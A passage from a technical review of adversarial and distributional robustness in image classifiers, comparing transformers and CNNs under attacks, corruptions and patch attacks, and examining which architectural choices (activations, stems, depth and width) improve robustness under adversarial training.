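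Among networks with ordinary training, the plain ViT held up best against larger adversarial perturbations. Swin-B and other transformers with higher clean accuracy lost accuracy faster. Swin-B did better on shifted images, with an mCE of 54.4 (lower is better) and 46.6% accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 64.6 and 33.3% for ViT-L trained on ImageNet alone. The ViT's advantage under attack has little practical value, because every network with ordinary training is far less robust to attacks than one trained against them.

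Pre-training can also improve one kind of robustness while reducing the other. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k makes Swin-B much more accurate on renditions, but it also made the Swins easier to attack. ViTs improved on both kinds of robustness. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review that covers language and science as well as vision, still lists brittleness under small perturbations as a weakness of transformers.

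Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested whether methods designed for corrupted images also protect against attacks. They chose two leading methods, CARD-Deck and PLAT, from the corruption ranking of *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust models. The table compares them with a ResNet-18 that had ordinary adversarial training. All three classify CIFAR-10 images, and the attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The shifted images include corrupted ones and new collections of similar pictures.

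| Network | Clean images (%) | Shifted images (%) | Clean images under attack (%) | Shifted images under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

CARD-Deck is almost 19 points more accurate than the ResNet-18 on shifted images, but the attack fools it on nearly every image. This result is for small images and compares methods rather than architectures, but it agrees with the sharp drop in ImageNet networks' accuracy under attacks of size 4/255.

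### Why accuracy under a weak attack misleads

Weak attacks overstate robust accuracy by different amounts for different networks, so they can rank the networks incorrectly.

ARES-Bench gives an example with two adversarially trained CNNs, a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152. The ResNet-152 was trained against larger perturbations and also has layers meant to remove noise from its feature maps. All three attacks have a perturbation limit of 4/255.

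| Attack | ResNet-101 (%) | ResNet-152 with denoising (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a single step | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.5 | 48.8 |
| AutoAttack | 42.2 | 41.0 |

The denoising network leads by 2.3 points under PGD but trails by 1.2 under AutoAttack. With 1,000 test images, 1.2 points is 12 images, so the two networks may be equally robust. Under PGD alone, denoising would have appeared to help.

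### Adversarial patches

A patch attack makes arbitrary changes to a small square of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe patches as among the most common physical attacks, since an attacker can print one and stick it on an object. Earlier studies had suggested that ViTs are more vulnerable to patches than ResNets, and one of them measured robust accuracy of 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50.

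Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, repeated the test with a stronger search. They used a single 16×16-pixel patch, about 0.5% of the image. The earlier studies had mostly placed patches so that each covered exactly one of the ViT's tokens. Croce and Hein also tried patches centred on the point where four tokens meet, and counted an image as robust only if no patch of either kind succeeded. The models they tested included XCiT-S, a transformer that adds depthwise convolutions to each block.

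| Training and patch position | DeiT-S (%) | XCiT-S (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on one token | 0.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary, across four tokens | 0.0 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary, worst case | 0.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial, on one token | 24.7 | 20.4 | 15.3 |
| Adversarial, across four tokens | 22.5 | 20.1 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial, worst case | 21.4 | 18.7 | 14.5 |

ResNet-50's lead over DeiT-S shrinks from almost 18 points in the earlier study to 1.2 points. The two studies used different test images, but that can hardly explain a fall from 24.0% to 1.2%. Croce and Hein's attack reduced another published figure, 13.1% for the larger DeiT-B with a patch fixed in the top left corner, to zero. The most robust of the three networks with ordinary training is a transformer, so the data do not support the claim that transformers are generally weak against patches.

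The adversarial training in these experiments used small changes to every pixel (an l-infinity limit of 4/255) and no patches, but it still raised robust accuracy against patches by 13 to 21 points. DeiT-S moved from last place to first. Its 2.7-point lead over XCiT-S is only 27 images and could be chance, but its 6.9-point lead over ResNet-50 is probably real. The lead does not depend on attention, however, since a ConvNeXt-T that Croce and Hein trained against the same l-infinity attack reached 21.9% on the patch test.

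### Adversarially trained networks on shifted images

Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested networks adversarially trained against perturbations of up to 4/255 on the shifted test sets. Each cell below gives the score after ordinary ImageNet training, then the score after adversarial training. They report 100 minus the mCE, but the mCE column gives the mCE itself.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
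|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 76.7 → 84.7 | 35.4 → 40.3 | 23.0 → 21.8 | 0.1 → 2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 → 77.1 | 46.8 → 61.2 | 51.3 → 56.8 | 38.2 → 43.6 | 36.6 → 12.2 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 → 76.8 | 54.4 → 60.7 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 32.4 → 39.3 | 35.8 → 13.1 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 65.7 → 63.4 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 23.7 → 35.7 | 11.4 → 8.9 |

Adversarial training raises accuracy on renditions for all four networks but lowers their clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-B gains 5.5 points on renditions and loses 6.7 on clean photographs. Its score on ImageNet-A also falls by two thirds, and its mean corruption error (mCE) rises by 14.4 points. After ordinary training it leads Swin-B by 7.6 points on corrupted images, but adversarial training removes that lead.

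Part of the effect comes from a change of training recipe. Liu, Dong and colleagues mostly used published weights for the ordinary networks but trained the adversarial ones themselves, with RandAugment and MixUp. The ordinary ResNet-50's scores match those of the old recipe. DeiT's recipe, which includes the same augmentations, added about three points on ImageNet-R to a ResNet-50 without any adversarial training, so the change of recipe might explain more than half of the 4.9-point gain here. The ordinary ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B were already trained with strong augmentation, so their gains are better evidence that adversarial training itself helps.

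ViT-B is the only one of the four to improve on corruptions. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that the attacked images act as extra augmentation, which a ViT needs because it has fewer built-in assumptions about images. The ordinary ViT-B is also a weak baseline, with clean accuracy six points below that of the better-trained DeiT-B. With DeiT-B as the baseline, adversarial training might well have lowered the ViT's scores too.

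The gains on renditions fit the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely less on texture. To test this, Liu, Dong and colleagues removed fine detail from images and measured how much each network needed to classify them correctly. On their scale, adversarial training lowered that amount from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50 and from 28.5 to 21.3 for ViT-B. Shao and colleagues had similarly found that the fine-grained part of a perturbation does most of the damage to a CNN. Adversarially trained networks also lost accuracy more slowly as the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe, perhaps because severe corruption destroys texture first.

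Liu, Dong and colleagues list style transfer among the shifts where training against attacks does not help, but most of their own scores contradict this. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet was higher after training against attacks for all 11 networks that they trained this way themselves and also tested after ordinary ImageNet training, including ViT-B, which went from 10.9% to 22.2%. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points for three XCiT transformers that other researchers had trained against attacks. The large losses are on changes of viewpoint and setting. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and rooms, ConvNeXt-B fell from 26.3% to 16.5%.

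According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), enlarging the smallest perturbation that fools a network provably increases its robustness to random noise. Intuitively, an attacker picks the most harmful direction, so random noise of the same size can do no worse. This argument does not extend to fog or a new viewpoint, which can change many pixels by far more than the usual attack limits allow.

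For users who don't expect attacks, more pre-training data is a better way than adversarial training to improve results on shifted images. Pre-training ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-21k helps about twice as much on renditions as adversarial training does, and it also raises clean accuracy.

### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offer an explanation for the losses on ObjectNet. They distinguish core features, which determine the correct label, from spurious features, such as the water behind a duck, which only happen to accompany the label in the training images. They argue that adversarial training can make a model spread its reliance over both.

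Their argument starts with a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X using weights θ. If the attacker may change the features by δ, with a distance of at most ε in the l_p norm, the worst squared error is

max over δ of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² = (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The attack adds ε times a measure of the weights' size to the ordinary error. This measure is the square root of the sum of squared weights for an l2 attacker, the largest absolute weight for an l1 attacker, and the sum of absolute weights for an l-infinity attacker.

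Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both equal the correct answer in training. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the core feature, and a model with weights (½, ½) uses both. Both are perfect without an attack. The attack then adds the following to their errors:

| Attacker | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | ε | 0.5ε |
| l2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| l-infinity | ε | ε |

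Training against l1 or l2 attacks therefore favours a model that uses both features. An l-infinity attacker can change both features by the full ε, so the model gains nothing by adding the spurious one. Using the spurious feature helps if it has a larger scale than the core feature. If it were three times as large, a model could put a weight of ⅓ on it alone, and the attack would add only 0.33ε. Any model that uses the spurious feature will make errors when that feature stops matching the label.

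Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing 20 adversarially trained ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s with ordinary ones. Half were trained against l2 attacks and half against l-infinity attacks, each at five strengths. On ImageNet-9, the test with swapped backgrounds, nine of the ten l2 models and five of the ten l-infinity models depended more on a matching background than the ordinary networks did. For the ResNet-50 trained against the strongest l2 attack, accuracy was 18.9% lower with a random background than with a matching one, compared with 9.7% lower for an ordinary ResNet-50.

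The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. When the two did not match, all ten l2 models and six of the ten l-infinity models lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks.

Moayeri and colleagues also expected corruptions to be less of a problem, because blur and noise affect the object and its background alike. In their ResNets, accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed at a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy, while accuracy on ObjectNet fell to a smaller fraction. ResNet-50 shows the same pattern in the ARES-Bench scores. Its accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 24% to 14% of its clean accuracy, while its accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near half, if plain error rates are about 79% of the mCE, as in Benz and colleagues' tests. By the same estimate, ConvNeXt-B's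 accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from about three quarters of its clean accuracy to two thirds. The ratio may therefore not stay constant for modern CNNs, which have more robustness to corruption to lose.

Conversely, spurious features can improve a network's accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that correlated with their categories. Networks kept more accuracy under attack when the tint predicted the label more reliably, as long as the test images had the same tints. This gain was up to four times as large as the gain on clean images. A network can therefore score well under attack by relying on a cue that will fail on other images.

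### Attacks on shifted images

A deployed network may face an attack on an image that is already unusual. Li and colleagues tested this situation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 706 models, most of them trained for robustness. They attacked each model on 23 kinds of shifted image, using the attack it had trained against. They used a faster method than AutoAttack and report that it gives similar results. On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity attacks and by 27 points for the ImageNet models.

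Robust accuracy on shifted images mostly followed a straight line when plotted against robust accuracy on ordinary ones. For ImageNet in fog, the line was nearly flat, so ten more points of ordinary robust accuracy brought only about one more point in fog. Extending each line to a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images gives a predicted ceiling:

ceiling = slope × 100 + intercept

Across ImageNet shifts, the ceiling was 43%. That figure is a long extrapolation, since the most robust network in ARES-Bench reached only 62.3% accuracy on ordinary images. A new training method also need not follow the same trend.

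Li and colleagues also conclude that more robust models lose more robustness under shift, and that further progress brings diminishing returns. The loss is larger when measured in percentage points. If attacks of unfamiliar kinds count as shifts too, robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 40.1% for the best model in their main comparison, and from 43.3% to 25.0% for the weakest. But each model kept about 57% of its robust accuracy.

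Some training methods failed badly on particular shifts. Models trained with HAT, for example, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of nine. Li and colleagues adapted effective robustness to attacks by measuring how far a model's robust accuracy on shifted images lies above the trend line. On this measure, newer architectures did better than ResNets, and ViT did best. Combining defences with methods for shifted images has so far been less successful. One model trained on several attacks, treating each as a separate kind of shift, had 26.2% robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 30.2% for the plain adversarially trained ResNet-18.

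Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, they report that adversarial robustness carries over to unseen kinds of images. They trained their models on several kinds of images, while Li and colleagues trained theirs on one. The two results are compatible, since robustness can partly carry over and still fall by a large margin.

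### Does one ranking predict the other?

Among networks with ordinary training, the ranking on shifted images does not predict the ranking under attack. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives a reason, finding that accuracy on many natural shifts rises with clean accuracy but l-infinity robustness does not, because ordinary networks have almost none of it whatever their clean accuracy. At smaller perturbation limits, where networks still differ measurably, the plain ViT leads under attack but trails on shifted images.

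Architecture rankings on shifted images and under attack agree much better when the attacked networks have been adversarially trained. ARES-Bench includes ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 14 networks, and Liu, Dong and colleagues did the adversarial training themselves for 11 of them. Ranking those 11 from best to worst by mCE after ordinary training and by accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training gives a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would mean identical orders. ConvNeXt-L comes first and ResNet-50 last in both. Clean accuracy after ordinary training predicts the order under attack almost as well, with a correlation of about 0.8, so general quality and size probably account for much of the agreement.

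Models that cope better with corrupted images do not always resist attacks better. Wide-ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with more channels, has a better mCE than ViT-B after ordinary training (59.6 against 65.7), but after adversarial training its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 39.3%, against 49.7% for ViT-B. Differences in the ordinary training recipes may have distorted the mCE comparison. ConvNeXt-B also clearly beats Swin-B on corruptions, but under attack it scores 56.8% and Swin-B 57.3%.

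Robustness to attacks and accuracy on shifted images also agree less when the training method varies. Across Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under attack on ordinary images showed no evident correlation with accuracy on shifted images without an attack, and on ImageNet the correlation was weak. Training methods differ in how much clean accuracy they lose for a given gain in robustness, so of two networks with the same architecture, the one that better withstands attacks can be less accurate on shifted images.

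## Which design choices help a CNN that is trained against attacks?

A CNN gains more robustness from adversarial training if it has a smooth activation function, a stem without max pooling, and many narrow layers instead of a few wide ones. Two parts of ConvNeXt, the inverted bottleneck and the single activation per block, lowered robust accuracy in tests, although using fewer activations had helped on shifted images. Most of these results come from training runs of about 15 epochs, and some components help only in combination.

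### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt, one change at a time

Croce and Hein trained the series of networks between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, as laid out by Liu and colleagues, against attacks. They trained each network on clean images first, then used those weights to start 16 epochs of adversarial training with single-step FGSM and an l-infinity limit of 4/255. They tested each network on 1,000 images with the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack. They also tested it against l2 attacks, which were not used in training, to see whether robustness carries over to another threat model.

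The workshop version of the study gives an l2 limit of 0.5, and the other version gives 2. The larger value is more likely, since Singh, Croce and Hein also used it in their later work.

| Change to ResNet-50 | l-infinity (%) | l2 (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 16.7 | 60.7 |
| 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks per stage | 27.5 | 18.5 | 62.0 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 29.6 | 13.6 | 61.8 |
| Depthwise convolution and 1.5 times the width | 28.5 | 19.6 | 63.0 |
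| Patchify stem | 27.4 | 35.4 | 61.4 |
| Patchify stem and depthwise convolution | 29.1 | 36.9 | 63.4 |
| Patchify stem and GELU | 33.4 | 37.6 | 64.4 |
| Patchify stem, GELU and depthwise convolution | 35.0 | 38.2 | 64.6 |

A score near 30% on 1,000 test images has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so none of the four changes clearly affected l-infinity accuracy by itself. The patchify stem and GELU together added 5.3 points, although their separate effects (−0.7 and +1.5) add up to only 0.8. Max pooling may explain this, because its gradient jumps when a different value in a window becomes the largest. Switching a ResNet to GELU leaves max pooling in its stem, whereas the patchify stem removes it. Croce and Hein did not test this explanation.

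They then added the remaining parts of ConvNeXt to the network in the last row:

| Step (each row keeps the changes above it) | l-infinity (%) | l2 (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchify stem, GELU and depthwise convolution | 35.0 | 38.2 | 64.6 |
| 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks per stage | 35.5 | 39.3 | 66.3 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 33.3 | 28.9 | 66.0 |
| Fewer activations and normalizations | 31.5 | 37.0 | 64.6 |
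| Layer normalization | 34.0 | 39.2 | 62.6 |
| Separate downsampling layers | 34.4 | 37.7 | 64.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5 | 36.7 | 65.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9 | 29.5 | 65.2 |

ConvNeXt-T is 9.8 points more robust to l-infinity attacks than ResNet-50, and the first three changes account for 6.9 of those points. The inverted bottleneck lowered robustness by 2.2 points, and removing activations and normalizations lowered it by another 1.8. These differences amount to 22 and 18 images, so the evidence for each is weak. The table has no row for the 7×7 kernel, but the kernel probably accounts for some of the 2.1 points between separate downsampling and ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale.

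Layer Scale multiplies each block's output by a small learned factor for each channel. It added 1.4 points against l-infinity attacks but took away 7.2 against l2 attacks, so the network that is most robust under the threat model used for training is not the most robust under the other.

### Why the stem matters for l2 attacks

The patchify stem more than doubled l2 accuracy, from 16.7% to 35.4%, without improving l-infinity accuracy. Croce and Hein conjecture that it acts as a kind of dimensionality reduction, because it processes separate groups of input values. For a perturbation of d colour values,

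l-infinity size ≤ l2 size ≤ √d × l-infinity size

A whole image has d = 150,528 colour values, so two perturbations with the same l-infinity size can differ in l2 size by a factor of up to √d, about 388. For a 4×4 patch, which has only 48 colour values, the factor is at most √48, about 7. If the network effectively deals with patches, the l-infinity and l2 threat models are more alike, and training against one should protect better against the other.

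The conjecture doesn't fully explain why the ordinary stem does so much worse. Each 7×7 window covers only 147 colour values, for which √d is about 12, but the windows overlap, so a single pixel affects several outputs. The patchify stem also removes max pooling, which might matter as much as using non-overlapping patches. Croce and Hein did not test these two changes separately.

### The same designs after 100 epochs

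Croce and Hein trained three of the designs for 100 epochs. The modified ResNet has the patchify stem, GELU and depthwise convolutions. The ResNet-50 here already uses GELU, so the table understates the distance from the original ResNet-50. In the last column, the attacker can change 100 pixels by any amount.

| Network | Clean (%) | l-infinity (%) | l2 (%) | l1 (%) | 100 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
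| ResNet-50 with GELU | 68.9 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 |

The modified ResNet closes more than three quarters of the gap to ConvNeXt-T in l-infinity accuracy. The stem and the depthwise convolutions together add 7.3 points to a network that already has GELU, compared with 5.4 points in the 16-epoch runs. Both networks resist attacks they were not trained on far better than ResNet-50 does.

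Training the modified ResNet and ConvNeXt-T for 100 epochs caused catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the single-step attack used in training but loses its resistance to stronger ones. Croce and Hein prevented this by using up to three attack steps for the modified ResNet and up to two for ConvNeXt-T. They also trained ResNet-50 with two steps, and it was as accurate as a version that Bai and colleagues had trained with one, so the extra steps probably explain little of the gap.

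### Deeper and narrower networks

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, searched more widely. They trained over 150 models on ImageNet and kept most of them close to ResNet-50's 26 million parameters, because larger networks tend to be more robust whatever their design. To save time, they used fast adversarial training, which lasts 15 epochs and uses a single-step attack. They measured robust accuracy on the full validation set with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. The figures below come from this procedure unless stated otherwise.

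In a follow-up, *Robust Principles*, the same group summarized the shape of a network by its width-depth ratio. For a network with n stages, where stage i has D_i blocks and W_i channels in its 3×3 convolutions,

WD ratio = [W_1/D_1 + … + W_(n−1)/D_(n−1)] ÷ (n − 1)

The formula omits the last stage because reducing that stage's capacity improves robustness. Earlier work attributes this to a smaller Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

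ResNet-50 has 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, with 64, 128 and 256 channels:

(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) ÷ 3 = (21.3 + 32 + 42.7) ÷ 3 = 32

The improved network has 5, 8 and 13 blocks, with 36, 72 and 140 channels:

(36/5 + 72/8 + 140/13) ÷ 3 = (7.2 + 9 + 10.8) ÷ 3 = 9.0

The researchers sampled networks with three to six stages and found that both clean and robust accuracy fell as the ratio rose. But networks with a ratio near zero trained unstably and were less robust. At each of several attack strengths, the researchers took the most robust 10% of networks, and the ratios of these groups overlapped between 7.5 and 13.5.

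Changing ResNet-50 to the deeper and narrower design raised robust accuracy from 30.59% to 33.87% and clean accuracy from 56.05% to 57.85%. Peng and colleagues found that deepening the network further eventually caused catastrophic overfitting, so the lower end of the range may be partly due to the single-step training attack.

The rule does not carry over directly to ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt-T has 3, 3 and 9 blocks with 96, 192 and 384 channels, so its ratio is 46, which is further from the recommended range than ResNet-50's. Yet in Croce and Hein's 100-epoch runs it was 9.5 points more robust than ResNet-50 with GELU. A channel in a depthwise convolution uses far fewer parameters than one in an ordinary convolution, so the same ratio doesn't mean the same trade-off.

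### Overlapping filters and later downsampling in the stem

With postponed downsampling, the ResNet stem loses its max pooling and the first block after the stem halves the grid instead. *Robust Principles* compares this design with patchify stems in a ResNet-50:

| Stem | Clean (%) | PGD at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.05 | 30.59 |
| 4×4 patches | 55.40 | 31.68 |
| 2×2 patches | 56.38 | 31.91 |
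| 4×4 filters, stride 3 | 55.75 | 32.41 |
| 4×4 filters, stride 2 | 56.58 | 32.83 |
| 4×4 filters, stride 1 | 56.72 | 33.20 |
| Postponed downsampling | 57.08 | 33.08 |

Patches of 4×4 pixels improve robust accuracy by about one point, and postponed downsampling improves it by 2.5. Each reduction in stride makes neighbouring 4×4 filters overlap more and raises robust accuracy, until it matches that of postponed downsampling. The researchers conclude that overlap and gentler downsampling both help, but the experiment can't fully separate them because a smaller stride changes both.

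Removing max pooling seems to matter most. When Peng and colleagues removed it in an earlier test without adding the new downsampling shortcut, the network was only slightly less robust than with the shortcut. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels added 1.47 points when tested by itself, with about 10,000 extra parameters. They also tried 3×3 and 5×5 filters in the stem, but training overfitted to the single-step attack and the networks lost all robustness.

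These experiments measured only l-infinity robustness, so they don't show whether postponed downsampling would match the patchify stem's large gain against l2 attacks. Croce and Hein also found little benefit from a patchify stem alone against l-infinity attacks.

### Why smooth activations help

Changing the activation function made a larger difference than changing the stem. In *Robust Principles*, replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 30.59% to 33.12%, and replacing it with SiLU raised it to 34.07%. SiLU multiplies its input x by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives a smooth curve much like GELU's. Versions with extra learned parameters did no better, with parametric SiLU reaching 33.76% and parametric ReLU 30.38%.

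Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that the kink in ReLU makes adversarial training less effective. The attack and the weight updates both use the gradient at one point to predict what happens a small step away.

Gradient-based attacks assume that the gradient changes little over a small step, and ReLU breaks this assumption near zero. If a unit's input moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of GELU changes only from 0.492 to 0.508. An attack shifts the inputs of many units slightly, so some of them cross zero. The attack may then follow a misleading direction and find a weaker perturbation, so the network trains on images that are too easy.

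Xie and colleagues tested whether better gradients during training make a network more robust. They kept ReLU for computing predictions but used the slope of a smooth function for computing gradients. Robustness improved when they did this for either the attack or the weight updates, and it improved most when they did it for both.

SiLU and GELU also differ from ReLU in giving small negative outputs for some negative inputs, which might help for another reason. As a control, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which returns zero for every negative input, as ReLU does. For x ≥ 0,

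SmoothReLU(x) = x − (1/α) log(αx + 1)

Smooth Adversarial Training reports that replacing ReLU with SiLU raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3%. Training the ReLU network for longer did not close the gap. SmoothReLU, a smooth version of ReLU, also beat ReLU, so smoothness itself seems to help. For positive inputs, SmoothReLU's slope is αx ÷ (αx + 1), which starts at 0 and rises gradually towards 1, and a larger α brings the curve closer to ReLU.

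Theory gives this account some support. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) analyses how abruptly the gradient with respect to the weights can change. After a tiny change in the weights, the worst perturbation may lie on the opposite side of the permitted set, up to 2ε away. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, this jump can change it by up to 2εL. The kinks in a ReLU network add constants to the bound that don't shrink, however small the change in the weights. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) similarly concludes that non-smooth activations make the loss more uneven in adversarial training. Both results are upper bounds, so they show that the gradient could change abruptly but not that it does in a real network.

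### Smoothness or low curvature?

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue instead that activations with low curvature make a network harder to fool. They define an activation's curvature as the largest value of its second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU.

A one-dimensional example illustrates the argument. Suppose a classifier's score is −1 for an image, its slope is 1, and its decision changes when the score reaches 0. If the slope stays constant, the attacker must move the image by 1 unit. If the slope increases by ν for every unit, the attacker needs the δ that solves

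−1 + δ + νδ²/2 = 0

This gives 0.83 for ν = 0.5 and 0.62 for ν = 2. The activation's second derivative directly affects the curvature of the whole network, so a flatter activation should tend to keep the attacker's distance larger. Singla and colleagues present this as intuition and do not prove that lower curvature always means more robustness.

In one experiment, ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step attack with a limit of 8/255. By the end of training, the ReLU network had 82.5% robust accuracy on its training images but only 49.3% on test images, while the SiLU network had 56.2% and 48.9%. SiLU's low curvature greatly reduced overfitting but did not make the final network more robust on test images.

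When the best checkpoint from each run was used instead of the last, ReLU scored highest, at 51.1% against 50.2% for GELU and 49.4% for SiLU. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, SiLU was 5.5 points better at the end of training, but the best checkpoints were almost equal. LeakyReLU, whose slope changes abruptly at zero, also avoided overfitting when that change was small. Singla and colleagues conclude that an activation need not be smooth to avoid overfitting.

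The two explanations come from different settings. Xie and colleagues used a single-step attack on ImageNet, while Singla and colleagues used ten steps. A misleading gradient does the most damage in a single-step attack, because additional steps can correct some of the first step's errors. Xie and colleagues also found that smooth activations did not always help on CIFAR-10.

The benefit of a smooth activation also depends on the rest of the training. Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained nine points of accuracy under AutoAttack when they replaced ReLU with GELU. But Peng and colleagues list a published ResNet-50 with ReLU, trained by a different procedure, that reaches 34.96%, about half a point below the GELU network. Most of the gain therefore disappears when the GELU network is compared with a better-trained ReLU network, although it still has 3.5 points more clean accuracy.

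*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, the CIFAR study that preferred 3×3 kernels, also found that smooth activations beat ReLU only if weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, left out the scale and shift parameters of batch normalization. *Robust Principles* responds that leaving them out is the correct implementation anyway. With that setting, it found that smooth activations helped on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

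### Fewer activations cost robustness

Both groups found that removing activations lowered l-infinity accuracy. Croce and Hein removed normalization layers in the same step, so their 1.8-point loss can't be assigned to the activations alone. The experiment in *Robust Principles* changes only the activations and tries every position in ResNet-50's block:

| Activations kept | Clean (%) | PGD at 4/255 (%) |
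|---|---|---|
| All three | 56.05 | 30.59 |
| Second and third | 54.81 | 30.34 |
| First and third | 53.91 | 29.62 |
| First and second | 51.54 | 27.05 |
| Third only | 51.03 | 28.15 |
| Second only | 47.18 | 24.12 |
| First only | 44.21 | 22.24 |

The reported averages are 30.43% with three activations, 29.00% with two and 24.84% with one, though the first figure comes from an earlier run of the same network. The averages overstate the loss from removing activations because they include networks whose remaining activations are badly placed. Keeping only the third activation, which follows the convolution that widens the block from 64 to 256 channels in the first stage, lowers the result by 2.4 points instead of almost six.

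Wang and colleagues found that the same position worked best in their similar ResNet-DW block, where it barely reduced clean accuracy. Under adversarial training, it reduces accuracy by five points. One possible reason is that removing non-linear steps limits the range of functions a network can represent, and Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images. The 15-epoch schedule might also exaggerate the drop.

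### Bottlenecks, kernels and normalization

The inverted bottleneck also did badly in both groups' experiments. Peng and colleagues varied the number of channels in the middle of the block from an eighth to four times the number at its ends. Robustness was highest at a quarter and a half and fell significantly as the middle grew wider, with the greatest damage in the later stages. In Croce and Hein's ablation, the inverted bottleneck lowered l2 accuracy by 10.4 points. Even so, ConvNeXt-T has an inverted bottleneck and was the most robust of their CNNs to l-infinity attacks, so its other features more than make up for the loss.

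Splitting the 3×3 convolution into two groups of channels raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 32.09%. The gain gradually shrank as the number of groups increased, up to fully depthwise convolution. Croce and Hein found a small benefit from depthwise convolution with extra width. Peng and colleagues also widened their networks to keep the number of parameters constant, but used a different block and stem.

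Larger kernels gave mixed results. Enlarging all of ResNet-50's 3×3 kernels to 7×7 raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 34.67% but tripled the parameters from 26 to 76 million, because these are ordinary convolutions. At about 46 million parameters, a deeper network reached 42.06% and one with 5×5 kernels reached 41.00%. Dilation, which spreads a 3×3 kernel's weights over a wider area without adding parameters, lowered robust accuracy to 28.38%. Peng and colleagues suspect that a larger receptive field helps the attacker, and that larger kernels improve robustness only by adding capacity. These experiments did not include the large depthwise kernels of ConvNeXt, which add few parameters.

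Removing batch normalization had a smaller effect. Dropping the first of the three batch normalization layers raised robust accuracy by about 1.2 points, but dropping a second brought no further benefit. Switching to instance normalization, which normalizes each channel of each image separately, left the network with almost no robustness (8.54%) because training barely converged.

### Adding the changes together

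*Robust Principles* combines its best components in a ResNet-50 and keeps the number of parameters at about 26 million. The standard deviation in robust accuracy over three training runs of each version was at most 0.31 points, so every step in the table is larger than the noise.

| Step (each row keeps the changes above it) | Clean (%) | PGD at 4/255 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05 | 30.59 | |
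| Deeper and narrower stages | 57.85 | 33.87 | 3.28 |
| Postponed downsampling and a wider stem | 58.00 | 34.90 | 1.03 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 60.22 | 36.43 | 1.53 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 62.02 | 39.65 | 3.22 |

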